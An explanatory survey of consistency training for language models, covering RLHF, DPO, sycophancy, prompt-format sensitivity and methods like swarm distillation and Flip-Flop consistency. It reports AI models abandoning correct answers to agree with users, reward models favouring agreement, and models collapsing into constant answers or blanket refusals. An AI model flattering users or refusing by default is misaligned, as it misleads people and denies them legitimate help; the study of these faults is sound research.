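# Training language models to answer consistently, without human preference labels

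## What consistency training is and what it would replace

Consistency training tunes a language model to give the same answer, or a suitably related one, to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Researchers have applied it to answers that change with the phrasing of a question, the format of the prompt or the opinions of the person asking. The training signal comes from the model's own outputs or internal states. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

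An invented example shows the fault. Someone asks a model which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offers four options: (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon, (D) carbon dioxide. The model correctly answers B, nitrogen. The person rewords the question ("Air is mostly which of these?") and gets nitrogen again. Then the person reorders the options, and the model still answers B, which is now argon. When the person returns to the original wording but adds "my guess would be oxygen, though I could be wrong", the model answers oxygen.

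Comparing the first and last replies shows that the model could produce the right answer and that an irrelevant remark changed it. The last reply alone would look like a gap in the model's knowledge. Shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want is called sycophancy. The question without the remark is the plain prompt, and the same question with it is the cued prompt. A transformation is any change to an input, such as these three, whose correct effect on the answer is clear in advance. Usually, the answer should stay the same.

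### How preference labels train a model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to act as an assistant. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that similar outputs become more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

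For most of what makes an answer good, no formula can supply the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way round this. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers; that record is a human preference label. From many labels they train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y). They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice:

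P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers.

Without a check, that last step drifts towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers:

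KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the tuned model and the starting model give every answer the same probability. If the starting model answered nitrogen and oxygen half the time each, and the tuned model answers nitrogen nine times in ten and oxygen once, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β penalizes drift from the starting model more heavily. In the exact solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

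That solution ties the reward to the ratio of new to old probabilities, so one can rearrange the equation to calculate the reward from the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this idea. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. This saves computing by removing the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, but DPO still needs the same human labels.

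That work is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches. Labels also become less useful as models change, because they work best on answers from the family of models being trained. AI feedback is a cheaper substitute that keeps the pairwise format but has a model compare the answers instead of a person. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias and AI labels as the reverse, and reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage despite its price.

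The other complaint is that a label records which answer a rater preferred, and that answer need not be correct. If raters even slightly prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model learns that preference and reinforcement learning amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, under light optimisation, sycophancy grows if answers endorsing a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers correcting it. The size of the effect depends on how often the model endorsed the false belief beforehand. In the formula above, with β at 1 and a one-point reward advantage for agreement, a model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time ends at 40%, while one that endorsed it 2% of the time ends at only 5%.

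To measure how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. So preference training can push towards flattery or away from it, and on most of these prompts it pushed away. The 30–40% figure is rough because the model was instructed to agree or correct, and its answers might differ without those instructions.

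One could instead keep the human preference labels and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops reinforcement learning from making sycophancy worse. Applying this penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and prompts on which the user is mistaken. Consistency training needs only the same question with and without the user's opinion.

### Scoring answers together

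In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) trace faults like sycophancy to the form of the training objective. Their main example is sycophancy, which led OpenAI to roll back a version of GPT-4o in 2025. Fine-tuning maximises a sum of log p(y|x) over examples, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum of expected rewards over prompts. Each term involves only one input, so neither sum compares the model's answer when the prompt includes the user's opinion with its answer when the prompt leaves it out.

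Their alternative scores a set of inputs and outputs at once. Take related inputs x₁ to xₙ, sample an answer to each, and apply a consistency function φ to the whole collection:

maximise E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

In the simplest version, φ is −1 when the inputs have a specified relation but the outputs lack the matching one, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, the inputs are two prompts that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and the outputs must mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers nitrogen 90% of the time when the prompt reveals no preference and 60% of the time when it does, and oxygen otherwise. Answers sampled from the two prompts match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the expected score is −0.42, which can be computed without knowing the right answer.

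An objective that rewards matching single draws rewards certainty as well as consistency. By the same arithmetic, a model that answers nitrogen 90% of the time on both prompts scores −0.18, even though its odds are the same on each, because two random draws sometimes differ. Comparing how often each answer occurs avoids this.

One objection is that consistency training only moves the difficulty, because someone must still decide which inputs belong together and how their answers should relate. Choosing legitimate transformations is a subject of its own. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing the correct one, and that current language models can do the checking. That seems right for a question about the atmosphere, but it is less obvious for open-ended advice, where two good answers may differ in emphasis without contradicting each other.

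Two kinds of relation cover most of the field. Write f for the model and g for a transformation of the input. Invariance means that the output stays the same:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

If g adds the user's guess about oxygen, the answer should still be nitrogen. Equivariance means that the output changes in a prescribed way, which a second transformation g′ describes:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

If g turns "nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere" into "nitrogen does not make up most of the atmosphere", then g′ should turn "true" into "false". Reordering the options involves both relations. The gas in the model's answer should stay the same, while the letter should change to the one that now labels that gas. In the opening example, the model's answer was invariant in the letter instead, and the gas changed.

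### Measuring agreement

With more than two versions of a question, a single number is handy. The agreement rate is the probability that two different versions, picked at random, receive the same answer. With V versions in all, of which n_c receive the answer c, it is

P = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1))

where the sum runs over the distinct answers. Say that ten wordings of the atmosphere question split seven to three between nitrogen and oxygen. Then P = (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. This is well below the 70% share of the majority answer, because every one of the 21 pairs that crosses the divide counts as a disagreement. A nine-to-one split gives 0.80, a five-to-five split 0.44, and ten different answers give zero. The measure connects directly to the objective above: averaging the simple φ over all pairs of versions gives P − 1.

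If seven wordings got oxygen and three got nitrogen instead, P would still be 0.53. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, which limits what agreement can prove.

### The constant answer

A model can reach high consistency by giving uninformative or identical answers, which is called collapse. For example, a model that replies "nitrogen" to every question gives the same answer to the original question, the reworded one and the cued one. It satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x and every g, its agreement rate is 1.00, and φ never falls below zero, so it is perfect by the invariance objective alone. A model that always replies "I can't help with that" does equally well, and is perhaps the more likely outcome in practice. Pres and colleagues warn of models that become overly cautious and so never contradict themselves.

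Equivariance helps a little. A model that always answers "true" fails the negation test, because the second statement should get "false". But a model that answers "false" whenever a sentence contains "not", and "true" otherwise, passes the test on every such pair without using any facts about the atmosphere.

Every method therefore needs a safeguard outside the consistency objective. Pres and colleagues see two workable ones. Developers can train for consistency alongside an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, with a weight λ balancing the two. Or they can apply consistency training afterwards, as a refinement, and use a penalty such as the KL divergence to keep the model close to where it started. The first option reintroduces preference labels if the ordinary objective is based on people's ratings. The second depends on the starting model already being good.

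### When true labels anchored the loss

The idea predates chat assistants and comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, built an early version for images, the Π-model. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random changes each time, such as shifting the picture slightly and switching off random units in the network. The loss combines the usual classification error on the labelled images with the squared difference between the two predictions on all images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the error rate with 4,000 labels fell from 34.85% to 12.36%.

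Collapse was already a problem, even with true labels in the loss throughout training. Laine and Aila raised the weight of the consistency term slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck in what they call a "degenerate solution", where it did not classify the data meaningfully.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*. They paraphrased film reviews by back-translation, using a program to translate each review from English into French and back. They computed the target from the original review with a fixed copy of the model, so training changed only the prediction on the paraphrase. With 20 labelled reviews, the classifier reached an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

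*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), published a year later, is a closer ancestor of the language-model methods. It took the network's prediction on a mildly altered image and, if its confidence reached 95%, used that prediction as the training target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. A target that comes from a model instead of a person is called a pseudo-label. With four labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, FixMatch classified 88.61% of test images correctly, with a standard deviation of more than three points across five choices of the forty labelled images. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) had formed the pseudo-label by averaging predictions over several altered copies of an image, which is similar to taking the majority answer across several wordings of a question.

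Xie and colleagues also explain why so few labels can go so far. Draw a point for every possible input and join two points whenever a transformation turns one into the other. If the transformations never change the correct label, each connected group of points shares one, and a single labelled example settles it for the whole group. Let P_i be the chance that a random labelled example falls in group i. With m labelled examples, the probability that the method cannot determine the label of a new input is

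Σ P_i(1 − P_i)^m

With ten equally likely groups and 20 labels, the chance that a given group receives no label is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Better transformations join more points, which leaves fewer groups to label. In *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ghosh and Thiery (2021) analyse the Π-model and similarly find that the consistency term spreads known labels to neighbouring points. They consider the quality of the transformations the dominant reason these methods succeed. They also found that training suffered when unlabelled examples far outweighed labelled ones in the consistency term, so they had to weight the two kinds of example separately.

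When m is zero, the probability in the formula is 1. Without labels, consistency can give every member of a group the same label, but it cannot determine which label is correct. Language models avoid this problem only because they have already learned from human writing, and usually from earlier tuning on human judgements, so their own answers can stand in for the missing labels. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how good those answers are.

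If the model is trained toward the majority answer, the ten wordings that split seven to three will all give nitrogen. If it is trained toward the answer to one particular wording, and that wording is among the three, they will all give oxygen. The agreement rate rises from 0.53 to 1.00 in both cases.

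## Choosing changes that should not alter the answer

Ten wordings of the atmosphere question form a valid training group only if they all ask the same thing. A developer has to pick a kind of change, apply it to many prompts and discard the cases where it altered the question. Seven kinds of change cover most of the published work. The examples here are made up.

| Change | Example | Usual way to produce it |
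|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What is the main gas in the Earth's atmosphere?" | A language model rewrites the question, or a program translates it into another language and back |
| Prompt template | "Question: … Answer:" in place of "Pick the right option" | People write several layouts, and a program puts every question into each |
| Order | Nitrogen moves from option B to option C, or two worked examples before the question trade places | A program rotates the list |
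| Language | "Quel gaz compose l'essentiel de l'atmosphère ?" | A person or a program translates the prompt |
| User identity | "I am a senior citizen." | A program fills in "I am …" from a list |
| User's opinion | "I think it's oxygen." | A program puts a wrong option into a stock phrase |
| Text around a harmful request | A request for a poison recipe becomes a scene in a novel | People or models write the surrounding text, and a program inserts the request |

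### Checking that the meaning survived

Rotating the options is the easiest change to check, because a program can map the chosen letter back to its option and check whether the chosen option changed. Rotation doesn't work for questions with an option like "all of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 78 questions with options of this type among the 1,140 they drew from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A developer has to remove such questions before rotating the rest.

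Paraphrases take more work to produce and check. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and kept only those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a smaller model tested whether each version entailed the other, meaning that the other follows from it. Testing only one direction would miss lost details. For example, "the clinic opens on Monday at nine" entails "the clinic opens on Monday", but not the reverse. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset.

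Other researchers check whether a change preserves the answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a reader who saw only the new version would reach the original answer. This test allows "30 minutes" to be replaced with "half an hour", but not "8 days" with "72 hours". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted any change that preserved the expected answer and the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the judged cases passed. Both checks rely on a known correct answer, which benchmarks have. But consistency training is supposed to work on unlabelled questions, where a developer can only compare the questions with each other.

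Reworded prompts need to be filtered even when the model writing them has careful instructions. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a 2026 study of how models make decisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts with instructions to preserve a long list of details. Two other models reviewed the results, and 23 prompts, or about 8%, were rejected by at least one of them. Looser methods do far worse. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations between inputs and outputs from 44 papers, including back-translation, and ran 36 of them on three models. They examined 937 apparent violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

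If a change does alter the correct answer, training on it does damage, because the loss pushes the model to give the same answer to two questions it had correctly answered differently. In testing, the same mistake causes a false alarm that wastes somebody's time.

### How far answers move

Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Some of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when the researchers took its answer from the probabilities it gave to each option. When another language model marked its written answers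 instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. But when they had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all twelve templates, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Average accuracy can hold steady despite these changes, because gains and losses cancel out, but consistency training is concerned with the individual changes.

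Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, yet up to 47% of the paraphrase groups contained conflicting answers. The researchers always used the model's most probable output, so random sampling does not explain the conflicts.

Option order has a large effect on small models. Hanna and Feng rotated the options and counted the questions for which the chosen option changed at least once. On MMLU, these were 20% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 23% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55% with Llama 3.1 8B. On the easier ARC-Challenge, the figures were 6%, 8% and 30%.

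Larger models cope better with some changes than with others. Romanou and colleagues tested two leading commercial models of 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the biggest drop within each type of change. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points to paraphrases but 6.5 to typos, odd spacing and similar noise. GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, lost 5.7 points to paraphrases and 9.3 to noise. The researchers ran each test once, so chance may explain part of these drops. They also suspect that paraphrases written by a language model can make questions easier by standardising the language. If so, a developer who trains only on such paraphrases will miss much of the variation in what people type.

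The most dramatic recent results should be read with caution. Thakur and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% when it also had to solve every rewording of a problem to get credit for it. Their benchmarks averaged about 20 rewordings per problem. A model that got each of 20 wordings right 95% of the time, independently, would get all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so a low score on this measure is compatible with high accuracy on any one wording. Their list of changes also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and they did not measure whether people agree with their automatic checks.

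Models differ most in consistency when the language of the question changes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral's model did so on 50.0%. It voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% figure is unreliable.

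Statements about the user have smaller average effects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told Llama 3.3 70B that the user had one of 18 identities, such as being a teenager, a Hindu or unemployed. Its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 points across these identities. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that markers of identity in a person's writing changed models' answers even when the person didn't state their identity. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants and applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

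### What people still supply

Calling those last results faults requires a view about what should affect a salary or a diagnosis. Few people would dispute that view here, but it is still a human judgement. Every choice of transformation assumes that some feature of the input is irrelevant, and measuring how often a model's answers agree with each other cannot show whether that assumption is true.

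Whether a detail should affect the answer depends on the question. "I am a woman" has no bearing on the composition of the atmosphere, but it may matter a good deal to a question about cancer screening. Zhang and colleagues have a language model decide, for each prompt, whether removing the identity would change the information needed to answer. Many training sets instead rest on the assumption that the changes should not alter the answer. For example, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use four to fifteen templates per dataset and assume that they all preserve the meaning.

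Training without human preference labels therefore leaves people with plenty to do:

- They choose the prompts.
- They choose the transformations and decide which prompts each one suits.
- They write the instructions for the filters and set thresholds, such as the 80% limit on shared words.
- They usually supply a starting model that earlier preference labels have already shaped. The models that write and check the paraphrases often have the same background.

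People no longer have to rate pairs of answers. A single decision that option order is irrelevant can cover a million questions, whereas a preference label covers only two answers to one prompt. This saves work, but a bad decision affects every question it covers.

### When a change should matter

A user's opinion is the hardest of the seven to classify because it can be evidence. A hesitant guess that air is mostly oxygen is very weak evidence compared with what a model has learned from textbooks, but a user's memory of which day the bins go out on their street is probably more reliable than anything the model has.

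Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models that resist users also resist better evidence. They added a claim to exam questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half the questions, the model had started out wrong and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's claim 21% of the time against 78%, but it also adopted the trustworthy source's claim less often, 27% of the time against 98%. Instructing the models to resist the user's views made them less likely to adopt claims from either the user or the trustworthy source.

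Those interventions were prompts and direct adjustments to activations, so they don't show what training would do. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gives more direct evidence. In its test, a simulated user offered the right answer in 1,000 cases that models had initially answered wrongly, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these valid corrections. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning before the answer, raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%, so some over-correction is avoidable.

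*Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts good corrections as well as abandoned right answers, and finds that the trade-off between them depends on how much a model may write before it answers. This suggests that consistency training should add opinions without giving a reason or source, and that a separate test should check whether the model still changes its mind when it should. Even with such opinions, training for strict invariance teaches the model to give them no weight.

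A stated profession raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests varied most between full-time workers and unemployed users, and it is hard to see why they should. Yet a hospital pharmacist asking about dangerous opioid doses may need figures that a model should not volunteer to someone in distress. The profession is still relevant even though the model usually cannot verify it and so has reason to be cautious.

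Context can also make a harmless request dangerous. Asking which cleaning products not to mix is usually an ordinary safety question, but not if the user's previous message describes a plan to hurt a flatmate. A developer may want the model to refuse to give a poison recipe even when the request is framed as part of a novel. Training the model to ignore everything around a request would achieve this, but the model would then also ignore the user's plan to hurt the flatmate.

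Pres and colleagues allow for such cases by sorting inputs into classes, which someone still has to define. Answers should stay the same within a class and change in a prescribed way between classes. For example, refusals may depend on the type of request, and advice may depend on the user's declared values. They add that the user should provide those values, and that a system should not infer them from protected attributes such as race.

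### Excessive invariance

Research on images shows that a model can become too consistent when its training covers changes that do matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes nuisance changes from semantic ones. Let o(x) be the correct label for an image x, as a person would judge it, and let Δ be a change to the image. Δ is a nuisance change if o(x + Δ) = o(x), and a semantic change if o(x + Δ) ≠ o(x). A network can go wrong by reacting to nuisance changes or by failing to react to semantic ones. The second fault is called excessive invariance.

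Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards to show that a classifier can ignore relevant features. They took the internal numbers that determine the class probabilities from one photograph and all the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes. They trace this to the standard classification loss, which does not reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few of them predict the label.

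Training for stability can make a model more likely to miss changes that should alter its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Such training teaches a model to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original, but changing only 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One network they studied was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers made changes within that limit that were meant to turn one digit into another, then asked people which digits they saw. The network kept reporting the original digit, as the guarantee required, so it agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by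 hand.

No limit ε on the size of the changes used in training separates harmless changes from those that alter the true label. For an input x, the smallest change that alters the label has size ε*(x). If ε is smaller than ε*(x), harmless changes larger than ε can still fool the network. If ε is larger, training includes changes that should have altered the answer. The same problem occurs in text, where inserting "not" adds one word and reverses a question, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

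### Is a relation easier to specify than an answer?

This strengthens the objection that consistency training only moves the difficulty into choosing which inputs belong together. Tramèr and colleagues prove a result that seems to support it. They consider a distance measure that places every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Building such a measure is as hard as solving the whole task, because anyone who had it could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest known example.

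Pres and colleagues note that consistency training only narrows behaviour that the model can already produce. They argue that proposing a related input also takes less skill than writing a consistent response from scratch. The proof does not refute this, because it concerns a measure that works for every pair of inputs. A developer needs only some pairs that certainly match and can leave out the doubtful ones, though the model then gets no training on them.

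Reordering multiple-choice options is a clear example of a change that someone can judge safe without knowing the answer. Answering a thousand chemistry questions would take a chemist, but someone who knows no chemistry can rotate their options, leaving out questions with options like "all of the above", and be confident that the correct substance stays the same in each.

Translating a medical question can change its correct answer. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out that a drug works the same way everywhere, but clinical guidelines often differ between countries. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, for example, the American guideline they cite combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the one for German-speaking countries uses a tool with around fifty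 variables beyond bone density, sex and age. Most benchmarks assume that medicine is the same everywhere, so they translate the question and keep the original answer.

They asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should stay the same across languages or adapt. Anthropologists favoured adaptation. Medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided, and American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adaptation while their German and Spanish colleagues did not. Language models playing the same professionals did not reproduce this split and overstated support for consistency among the medical and technical groups. This is a reason not to use a model to decide which pairs should have the same answer, since it might well approve too many.

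Stating where the patient lives in every version of the prompt resolves part of this dispute, because the model no longer has to infer the country from the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines inconsistency as a difference between answers in different languages when the user's profile is fixed. A question about osteoporosis from a patient in Munich should then get the same advice in German and in English. But someone must first realise that the country matters, and Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the medical questions where it matters from those where it does not.

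## Learning from the majority answer across wordings

Training a model to answer consistently across different wordings of a question requires a target answer for the whole group. Often nobody knows which wording draws the best answer from the model. The target can then combine its answers across the wordings, for example by averaging the model's predictions or taking its most common answer. These methods can give different targets because only the average takes into account how confident the model is in each prediction.

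### Averaging the predictions

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained towards the average with a method they called swarm distillation. For an unlabelled item x, the method picks two prompt templates at random, i and j. The model's prediction under template i supplies a pseudo-label ŷ, and training makes ŷ more probable under template j:

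L = −E[log p(ŷ | x in template j)], with ŷ drawn from the prediction for x in template i

Each update holds the prediction under template i fixed and changes only the prediction under template j. Because the pairs are random, the prediction under each template serves as a target for all the others. Hejabi and colleagues later proved that these updates pull every prediction towards the average over all templates.

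Suppose the model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.9 under three of ten wordings, 0.6 under four and 0.3 under three, with the remainder on oxygen. The average is 0.6, so training lowers the probability of nitrogen under the first three wordings and raises it under the last three. The model then favors nitrogen under all ten. But if seven wordings give nitrogen 0.55 and three give it 0.05, the average is 0.4, and training moves all ten to oxygen even though seven of them favored nitrogen.

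The loss contains nothing but agreement, so collapse minimises it, and that is what happened on almost every dataset when Zhou and colleagues let training change all the model's parameters. On one three-way classification task, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 8.9%. They took two precautions. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, here about 1.7 million in a model of 3 billion. They also stopped training early, using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects the agreement rate for chance:

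κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

P̄ is the agreement rate averaged over all items. P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if the model answered at random under each template, using each label as often as it does overall. If the agreement rate on a yes-or-no task is 0.85 and the model answers yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.70. If the model answers no 90% of the time at the same agreement rate, chance agreement is 0.82 and κ is 0.17. Zhou and colleagues kept the copy of the model saved just before κ began to decline steadily, a selection method that requires no labels.

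Their starting model was T0, which had been trained on many tasks written as prompts. Swarm distillation raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version on nine of 11 datasets, all from kinds of task it had not been trained on. The largest gain was 10.6 points, from 64.6% to 75.2%, on RTE, where the model judges whether one text implies another. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues had tuned their training settings on the same labelled RTE items they used for the test. The next largest gain was 6.4 points, on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

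To test how much of the gain came from agreement between templates, Zhou and colleagues ran the same training with i and j always equal, so that the model learned from its own prediction under the same template. The model gained only 0.3 points on RTE, so agreement between templates accounts for nearly all of the improvement there. On HellaSwag it gained 4.7 of the 6.4 points, so most of the improvement had little to do with wording.

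On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3% while κ rose from 0.26 to 0.46. Accuracy had improved earlier in the training run, but the stopping rule selected a later, less accurate version of the model.

Swarm distillation did less well on open-ended requests. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' answers with its own. After swarm distillation, the quality of answers from three Llama 2 chat models varied slightly less across wordings, but their average win rates fell. The 70-billion-parameter model's rate dropped from 29.2% to 26.4% and the 13-billion model's from 24.0% to 22.1%, while the smallest model's barely changed. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may be worse than the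 text they originally trained on. T0 also had more room to improve, since its accuracy on several of the 11 datasets was close to chance.

They also tried combining the wordings without any training, by averaging the model's next-word probabilities across all the wordings as it generated an answer. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate was 31.4% with this method, compared with 9.4% for the worst wording of each request and 29.2% for the average one, but the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than its previous average. *TATRA* (2026) similarly leaves the model unchanged and takes a majority vote over paraphrases of a classification question. These approaches multiply the computation needed for every answer, whereas training only has to be done once.

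### Taking a vote

Flip-Flop Consistency, the method of Hejabi and colleagues, replaces the average with a majority vote. For each item it works as follows:

1. Put the item into all V templates. Under each one, score every possible label by the average log-probability of its tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes), and take the highest-scoring label as the prediction.
2. Count the predictions. If more than half are the same label, that label becomes the pseudo-label c\*. If not, skip the item.
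3. Train the model to give c\* under every template.
4. Rank the templates that produced c\* by how far its score exceeded that of the next-best label. The top few form a confident group T. All other templates form a group S, which contains both the dissenting predictions and the unsure ones.
5. Pull the predictions in S towards the average prediction in T, and pull the predictions in T towards each other.

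If every template already gives c\* with enough confidence, they all go into T and there is nothing in S to pull.

Step 3 uses what Hejabi and colleagues call consensus cross-entropy:

L_vote = (λ / V) Σ −log p(c\* | version v), summed over all V versions

Step 5 uses an alignment loss. Write q_s for the model's output distribution under a template in S, and q_T for the average distribution over T:

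L_align = (w / |S|) Σ KL(q_s ‖ q_T) + β JSD(T), summed over the templates in S

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the group's members from their mean, so it is zero when the members are identical. The weight w grows with the gap between the two groups' average log-probabilities for c\*, within limits the developer sets.

The model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.9 under three of the ten earlier wordings, 0.6 under four and 0.3 under three, so nitrogen wins by seven to three. For RTE, which also has ten templates, Hejabi and colleagues put three in the confident group. With the same setting here, the three wordings at 0.9 form T, and S contains the four unsure wordings and the three that favour oxygen.

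The average of −log p(nitrogen) over all ten is 0.60, and the three dissenting wordings contribute about three-fifths of it. If nitrogen and oxygen are the only possible outputs, the KL divergence from q_T is 0.31 for each unsure wording and 1.03 for each dissenting one, or 0.62 on average over S. The JSD term is zero. With the RTE values of λ = 0.4 and limits of 0.05 and 0.35 on w, w comes to 0.22 and the total loss is

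0.4 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.62 ≈ 0.38

Swarm distillation would have pulled the confident wordings down to 0.6. Here the loss falls as every wording moves to 0.9 and beyond.

### Results on short answers

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on the same 11 classification datasets as Zhou and colleagues, with 4 to 15 templates each. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, separately on each dataset. Besides the agreement rate they report F1, which combines two measures of correctness for a given label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds:

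F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With several labels, one can compute F1 for each and take the mean.

On Qwen, the average agreement rate over the 11 datasets rose by 11.62 points, and F1, averaged over templates, rose by 8.94. The standard deviation of F1 across templates fell by 3.29 points. On Llama, agreement rose by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. Swarm distillation, run on Qwen for comparison, lowered agreement by 0.38 points and raised F1 by 1.40.

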